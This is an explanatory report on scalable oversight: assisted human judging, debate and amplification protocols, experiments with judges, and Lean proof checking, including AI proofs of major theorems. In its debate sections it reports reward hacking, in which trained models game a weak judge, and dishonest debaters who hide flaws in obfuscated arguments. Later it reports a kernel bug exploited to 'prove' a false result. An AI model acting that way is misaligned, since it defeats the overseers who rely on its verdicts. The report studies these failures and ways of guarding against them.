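With help, people were worse at supplying those corrections. When they could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Splitting the task into parts with Google's Gemini raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but cut accuracy on Gemini's mistakes from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy can therefore hold steady or rise while people get worse at the judgments for which a developer might want them. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so some of the difference may have other causes. The people who saw Sonnet's candidates did not know how it ranked them, yet they seldom chose a correct alternative when its top-ranked answer was wrong. Routing did no better than in the earlier study. Even the best rule for each of 260 set-ups was on average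 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

*Confirmation bias* describes a similar problem with long answers from GPT-4. Some participants received structured research guidance from the same model to help them check its claims. The paper concludes that helping people judge an AI that is usually right is difficult.

Sending work to people also costs money, and how much depends on whether the AI is less confident in the answers it gets wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Meeting a reliability target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. On 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews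 than Sonnet 5, even though the two systems are about equally accurate.

### Why keep the person?

If a person's involvement doesn't make an AI's judgments more accurate, a developer needs another reason to keep the person. There are several, and they call for different ways of involving the person.

An AI judge may fail in ways its average score doesn't reveal. It may share blind spots with the system whose work it judges, or someone may have tampered with it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. A person is therefore a more independent check than a second model, even if that person is less accurate. But the check is only independent if the person judges at least some of the work without seeing the AI's verdict.

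Other reasons concern authority. Some decisions depend on what people want, such as how much risk patients should accept for a faster treatment, and being accurate about facts does not entitle an AI to settle them. The law may also require a person to answer for a decision, and that person needs enough time to understand it and the power to refuse. Someone who approves whatever the critic approves does not provide an independent check or real accountability, and it is doubtful whether the verdict is still a human one.

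A developer who mainly wants to stop dangerous actions can record the person's verdict before showing them the critic's objections, then let either the person or the critic block the action. The first verdict is worth recording because Shi's unaided raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for raters given the two kinds of help. This approach causes more false alarms, because the raters with help were better at recognising safe plans.

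## Debate and decomposition: judging a large argument through small parts

A critic's objection helps a person only if they can tell whether it is correct. An objection to one lemma in a 2,000-page proof may be nearly as hard to judge as the proof. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed two methods to address this problem. Both break a large question into smaller ones that a person can answer. In iterated amplification, the person combines the answers to the smaller questions. In debate, two AI systems argue until their dispute narrows to one small question, and the person answers only that one.

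### Iterated amplification

Suppose a city must choose between two public transport designs. One person cannot weigh everything that matters, and comparing their results would take about ten years. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) suggest that the person ask several copies of an AI system smaller questions, such as which routes each design would serve badly and what each would cost to maintain. The person must still make value judgments, such as how much disruption during construction is acceptable.

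The AI system learns from this in a repeating cycle:

1. The person answers a sample of hard questions, using the system's answers to sub-questions.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is to choose sub-questions and combine the answers, and does the same for many more questions.
3. The system trains to give the resulting answers directly.
4. The improved system answers the sub-questions in the next round.

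At first the system's answers are useless, so the person has to work alone. Once the system has learned to copy the person's simple answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. If all goes well, the final system's answer approximates the one an enormous team of copies of the person would give. But the system produces that answer in a single step and may reach it differently, so whoever receives it cannot look up the smaller answers behind it.

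The method assumes that a person with several copies of the system does better than one copy alone. Even a 10% improvement gives the system something to learn from. But someone must be able to split hard questions into easier ones and notice if an important one is missing. The AI that Xu and colleagues used failed at this with the deceptive tutor.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training cycle on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The system learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiment shows that the cycle can be stable but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that people can split up real questions.

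### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game between two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob:

1. Both see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and both train to win.

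In one example of debate, a person asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to compare every feature of the two places, because the dispute now depends on how long a passport takes. If Alice then switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, since Bob has already beaten her first answer. After training the systems, the developer can use their answers without running a debate each time.

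The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say that whether lying is harder is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by setting.

The potential gain from debate is clearest in long arguments. Suppose Alice presents a calculation of a million steps, one of which is false. A person who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 2,800 hours to read it. In a debate, Alice must state the intermediate result after step 500,000. If that result is wrong, the mistake is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. Her opponent, Bob, says which half he disputes. Alice then states the result in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds only one step is in dispute, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The person checks that step. Bob wins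 if it is false and loses if it is correct, as it will be if the whole calculation is sound.

The person must be able to understand the step they are asked to judge, including the intermediate results on either side of it. If they misjudge it, the debate gives the wrong verdict. Bob also has to know which half contains the mistake.

### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this with a computer program in place of the human judge. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If it is given only an answer and supporting evidence, it can settle questions in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. If it judges a debate in which both sides play perfectly, and the number of rounds may also grow polynomially, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class a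 computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many prime numbers there are up to a very large limit. Alice states the count for the whole range and for each half, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always play optimally. Its judge is a program, whereas a human judge may hold false beliefs before the debate begins. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that scalable oversight research should centre on learning. Learning matters because a perfect strategy is of little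 use to a developer if training doesn't find it.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

If Bob knows that the million-step calculation is wrong but not where, he can only guess which half contains the error each time the calculation is halved. He then reaches the false step in about one in a million debates and loses the rest to a false argument.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported something similar when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They found remedies for several kinds of evasion and ambiguity, but a dishonest debater could often still build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater kept adding plausible claims, each with about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong. After enough of these, the debater had probably assumed several falsehoods, without knowing which, and could use them to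 defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

Factorisation is a simple example. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice still argues that it has none, because there are none below some well-chosen number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To identify a false one reliably, whatever X Alice chooses, he would have to be able to find the factors, which is practically impossible.

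Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because a judge could learn that failing to find a factor proves little. They saw no similar clue for judges in the physics debates. An honest expert explaining something to a layperson may also need dozens of essential steps. If an argument has 30 such steps and a judge is 99% sure of each, independently, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion. At 96% per step, that falls to 29%. In partial outlines of two honest arguments, each already about 30 claims long, the debaters' largest disagreement over any of the smallest claims was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. Few judges can tell those levels apart. The judge therefore sees much the same thing whether the argument is sound or flawed. Every step checked so far is fine, and a debater insists that there must be a mistake somewhere in the long argument.

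Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can be trusted if the argument is small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. Later theoretical work has developed both possibilities.

### Arguments that the debaters can check in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debater defending an answer to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent predicts what a person would say about each step and points to one that it considers false. A person judges only that step.

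They prove that an honest debater can win this way with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. In the million-step calculation, a person reads only one step, while a computer reads them all. With a long contract drafted by an AI system, a person might read a few sentences.

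This avoids obfuscation because the opponent no longer has to guess where the flaw is. But the AI system must be able to produce the complete argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a calculation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in that form. Barnes and Christiano noticed the same problem earlier with human experts, who are often justified in being 90% sure of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step. The theorem also treats human judgment as correct by definition, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that people make consistently.

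### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob can admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim further. She scores if she is right about the direction of his error, which is measured against Bob's own later estimates in the early rounds and against a person's judgment in the last round.

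Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice cannot tell which of these estimates is badly wrong, so her false argument earns her almost nothing.

The protocol has two guarantees. An honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice's average winnings down without using much more computing power than she does, provided that each claim splits into only a few sub-claims. An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her argument is *stable*. Stability means that if each sub-claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a modest number. (A version from July 2026 corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.)

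For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. The majority verdict changes only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If only a bare majority of studies support the drug, a single mistake could reverse the verdict. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even true ones, in order to keep out obfuscation.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Bob either shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes or pursues one sub-claim, picked at random with carefully chosen probabilities. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be misreported. Ten random picks from the papers she counts will include a misreported one about 94% of the time. If she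 relies on 50 papers out of 99, Bob objects that one error would overturn her claim, and she loses. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the 2025 protocol limits a dishonest Alice only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the work needed to find a flaw. If an argument has *d* levels of sub-claims and even the best way of splitting it has sensitivity ρ at each level, the work grows at least as fast as ρ^d for any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box it can only query. In the million-step calculation both halves must be right, so ρ is 2 at each of the 20 levels, and 2²⁰ is about a million. A debater who has no idea where the false step is must therefore do work of the same order of magnitude as checking the whole calculation. Debate saves much more work on a conclusion with many separate pieces of support,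 such as a review of 99 papers, than on a long chain of steps.

### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments have tested something much simpler than these protocols. A judge chooses between two answers after reading a few short speeches.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had writers defend a right and a wrong answer to questions about long stories. Judges read one argument for each answer and could also look at the story for a limited time. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a counter-argument on each side and allowed five minutes per judgment.

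In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. The debaters were mostly members of a university debating team, though GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions. For comparison, other judges questioned a single *consultant*, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues also hid the story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but used AI debaters throughout.

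Two later studies chose judges according to what they already believed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people in total. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, which had no hidden text to quote from.

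| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Time to read the story properly | 74.8% (no arguments) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 74% (consultant) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The story | 80% (consultant) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The story | 60% (no help) | 88% |
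| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, mainstream judges | Expert knowledge | 64.2% (same judges beforehand) | 71.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Expert knowledge | 41.3% (same judges beforehand) | 57.6% |

The clearest gains come from experiments in which judges lacked information. Someone who has not read a story can often answer a question about it once a debater quotes the right sentence. Debates between humans revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the debaters were choosing their evidence well.

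Judges did no better with GPT-4 debates than with GPT-4 consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When a consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were wrong 13% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4 and 40% of the time if it was a human. In about half of the errors with human consultants, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent would have had an incentive to supply. Today's models are better debaters than GPT-4 and probably better liars, so adding an opponent may help judges more now than it did in 2023.

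A consultant who must lie half the time is a harsh comparison, since an ordinary AI system is usually trying to give the right answer. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy too. In the COVID-19 study, consultancy also lowered the accuracy of judges with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

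Carro's experiment is closer to the case of an overseer who lacks expertise, and its results are much weaker. Debate corrected many false beliefs, but judges who chose between two statements still did only slightly better than random guessing. Weighted votes among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. When the final question was about a related topic that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

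### AI judges who lack skill

Experiments with AI judges are cheaper and can cover harder tasks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But according to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly for the answer when the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

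Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps weak judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic of the same strength could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge saw the whole task and the solution. In one pairing, the debater could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%, so the judge clearly lacked skill at them.

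Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than when the proposer argued alone, while their false alarm rate hardly changed. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked less themselves when there was a critic, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. A good critic gives the judge something to test, such as an input on which the program fails. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. These debates therefore seem closer to the critiques in the earlier assisted experiments than to the long exchanges that the theory describes. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

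Some judges may do better without an adversarial format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach consensus. The weakest AI judge was 6.3% more accurate than with debate, but stronger judges were 3.7% and 2.8% less accurate. Results also differ between models of similar ability. In one of Carro's set-ups, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for human judges in testing whether debate helps people.

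### Training debaters to win

In nearly all these experiments, the AI debaters had not trained against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

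When the model was trained alone for the judge's approval, it optimised against the judge, and its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The judge's verdicts then stayed about as informative throughout training. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With debate, the model also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the extra two points because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

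The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining subtle mistakes. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Neither experiment used human judges, so they don't show how well people would resist debaters trained this way.

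### How far debate extends the assisted standard

The evidence supports extending the assisted standard to work that is too long for a person to read, provided an AI critic can find its flaws and a person can confirm them. A security hole in a large program qualifies if the critic can supply an attack that the person can run. A false statement about a long document qualifies if the critic can quote the passage that contradicts it. In these cases, one good objection may be enough. Before extending the standard, the developer should measure whether the critic is better than the human judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

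The evidence is much weaker for arguments that no AI system can check in full. The theorems cover robust arguments of this kind, but none of the experiments in the table had people follow a long argument down to a single decisive step. Barnes and Christiano tried this, and their debaters learned to hide the flaw. In AI safety research, the smaller questions may also be as vague as the original one and share its errors. As with a panel that cannot judge, a debate that ends in "there must be a mistake somewhere" should count as a rejection, even though this will exclude some sound work.

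Debate also cannot supply evidence that doesn't exist yet. Two AI systems could argue about whether the mid-stage trial of rentosertib showed signs of harm, and a doctor could settle the point by looking at one patient's blood tests. If they argued about whether the drug prolongs life, they would soon reach a question that no one can answer without results from the larger trial.

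## Proof checkers and what a person must still judge

In the debate over a million-step calculation, a person still has to judge one step, whereas a proof checker checks every step. Lean, the proof checker used for most of the AI proofs of 2026, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its *kernel* is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic.

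Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. Given m = a + a and n = b + b, the author has to name a k for m + n and show that it works. The right choice is a + b, and the kernel checks each rearrangement that turns (a + a) + (b + b) into (a + b) + (a + b). If the author names a × b instead, the kernel rejects the proof. It also rejects a proof that leaves out the rearrangement, even though any reader could fill it in.

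The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of who found it or how. Authors usually write short commands, which other parts of Lean expand into the full chain of steps. Those parts are untrusted by design, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), so an error in them should not let a false theorem through. The checker's detection rate for mistakes of logic is therefore close to 100%, however long the proof. Its false alarm rate on ordinary mathematical writing is also close to 100%, because nearly every correct proof in a journal leaves gaps for the reader. Somebody has to fill those gaps before the checker can accept the proof, and AI systems can now write millions of lines of Lean to do it.

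When a proof checker accepts a proof, people no longer have to judge the argument, but they still have to judge the statement and the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only the first. The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them.

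Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned this into a practical test in November 2026, on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Before anyone calls a theorem correct because of AI-generated Lean code, they should ask four questions:

1. Does the formal statement say what the informal one says?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
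4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### Getting the statement right

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks correct but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed.

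People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is accidentally too weak, like the one the five experts found in OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, is more dangerous because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

The formal statement can also be of a different theorem from the paper's main result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Those three had a sign error and no Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some code, but of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, and the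 main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the translations were complete. The main theorems may all be true, but a reader who took the presence of Lean code as confirmation would be relying on a check that nobody had made for about 13% of them. For many of the others, nobody had yet gone through all four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

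A Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with the informal one quickly, unless the formal one depends on long definitions. A recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines just to state it. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the objects on that list, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

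That is good evidence against random slips, but weaker evidence against errors that make a theorem easier to prove. A system that writes both the definitions and the proof has more chances to benefit from such errors. Mathlib, Lean's main library, is safer to build on because human experts have checked its definitions.

### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

Even if the formal and informal theorems match, their proofs may differ. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. It published a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ.

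One written lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function in terms of the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. The written and Lean versions also give different bounds on the fluid's pressure and prove them differently. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue only that the code cannot be used to confirm the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong.

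A smaller example shows how an AI system can repair a bad proof while translating it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

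The usual procedure encourages this, because the AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not check whether the translation follows the original proof. If the original proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

Someone who needs only the theorem can ignore the written proof, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives has to check it separately.

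Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether any given program halts. Like Wentworth's halting program example, this rules out a method that always works but is little evidence about typical papers. In practice, AI also helped to find the mismatches. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the discrepancy in just over three minutes, though confirming it by hand was slow and delicate.

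### Compiling the code and comparing the theorem

Compiling a proof can take more computing power than a mathematician has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and it compiled there. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

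Code can compile and still prove something other than the advertised theorem. Suppose one of a library's thousands of files contains its own definition of the Riemann zeta function, which makes the function equal to 1 everywhere. The function then has no zeros, so any claim about where its zeros lie is trivially true. The library's final theorem would look exactly like the Riemann hypothesis. An author could also add the desired conclusion as an extra axiom, which Lean allows.

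A program called Comparator guards against both tricks. Somebody first writes a short *challenge* file that contains only the statement, uses only trusted definitions from Mathlib and leaves a blank where the proof should be. Comparator then checks that the submitted library proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions, and that the proof uses only the standard axioms. People therefore have to read the challenge file but not the library.

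### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All of this depends on the kernel, which is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, made with the help of AI. The kernel accepted it, but it was not a valid proof. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

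It exploited the way the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean lets authors define new kinds of objects, such as trees whose branches are lists of trees. To check a definition like this, the kernel first builds a simpler version. If the original had a parameter that its components never used, the simpler version left that parameter out, so the kernel never checked it. By putting an invalid expression there, an author could get the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

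Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. De Moura and colleagues had a fix within an hour.

Users can guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written kernel. The main one, nanoda, checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. But a week-old version of nanoda accepted the false disproof anyway, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The disproof used an invalid expression that got past both programs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

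Two checkers with independent bugs are very unlikely to miss the same accidental mistake. This does not apply to a proof that a person or AI system has selected because it passes both. Checkers can also share a bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official Lean kernel because it copied that kernel's handling of the definitions involved.

Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. But AI has become very good at finding such bugs. After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the official kernel, all of which Nanoda would have caught.

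### Checkers that come with a proof

Breitner wanted a proof checker that people could trust without assuming its programmers had made no mistakes. He first had Claude build one that justified each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but this took too much extra work for every proof. His next checker, con-leche, comes with one general proof that covers everything it could accept.

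According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both con-leche and a proof that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets, under Breitner's close supervision. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method therefore cannot accept a contradiction. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

The guarantee covers con-leche's method, but a fault in the compiler, the software that turns its code into a running program, could still produce a wrong verdict. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well. Some circularity remains, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But for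 a false theorem to be accepted, a bug would now have to corrupt that particular proof and also leave con-leche able to accept the theorem.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Lean began shipping with these checkers in October 2026, and a month later mathematicians needed them for the most famous open problem in their field.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. This would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and that almost all of them are wrong.

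On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof existed only as Lean code, with 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. It also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that number a joke and gave the real one as about 60,000.

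The first of Buzzard's questions was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's functions need a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1.) *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of Alpöge's files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 serve only to prove it.

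Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the rest the same day and kept a public log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| about 18:17 | Run every file through Lean's kernel again | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Check the whole proof with nanoda | Accepted |
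| 21:19 | Check the whole proof with con-leche | Accepted |
| 21:19 | Compare the theorems with a separate challenge file | All five match |
| about 21:55 | Check every file with lean4lean | All accepted |

The theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, while con-leche finished in just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time had returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche.

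The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of Buzzard's four questions favourably. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several more proof checkers had accepted it. By contrast, twelve referees spent years checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not finish.

Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, so an error that Claude was prone to might in principle have affected all three. But a human programmer, Chris Bailey, wrote nanoda, and the official kernel also accepted the proof. Anyone with a large enough computer, including critics, can repeat the checks from the published files. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes a supposed debunking of the proof that many people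 shared. To debunk a Lean proof, a critic has to show that one of Buzzard's four questions has the wrong answer, and others can then test that objection.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and started on an explanation. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page working guide he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so a reader who wants to be certain of them still has to rely on the Lean code.

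*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives a shorter account in 14 components. Most of the difficulty lies in proving a bound on how large certain sums over primes can grow in one direction. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, those sums would exceed the bound somewhere, so there is no such zero. A symmetry of the function then excludes zeros to the left of the line.

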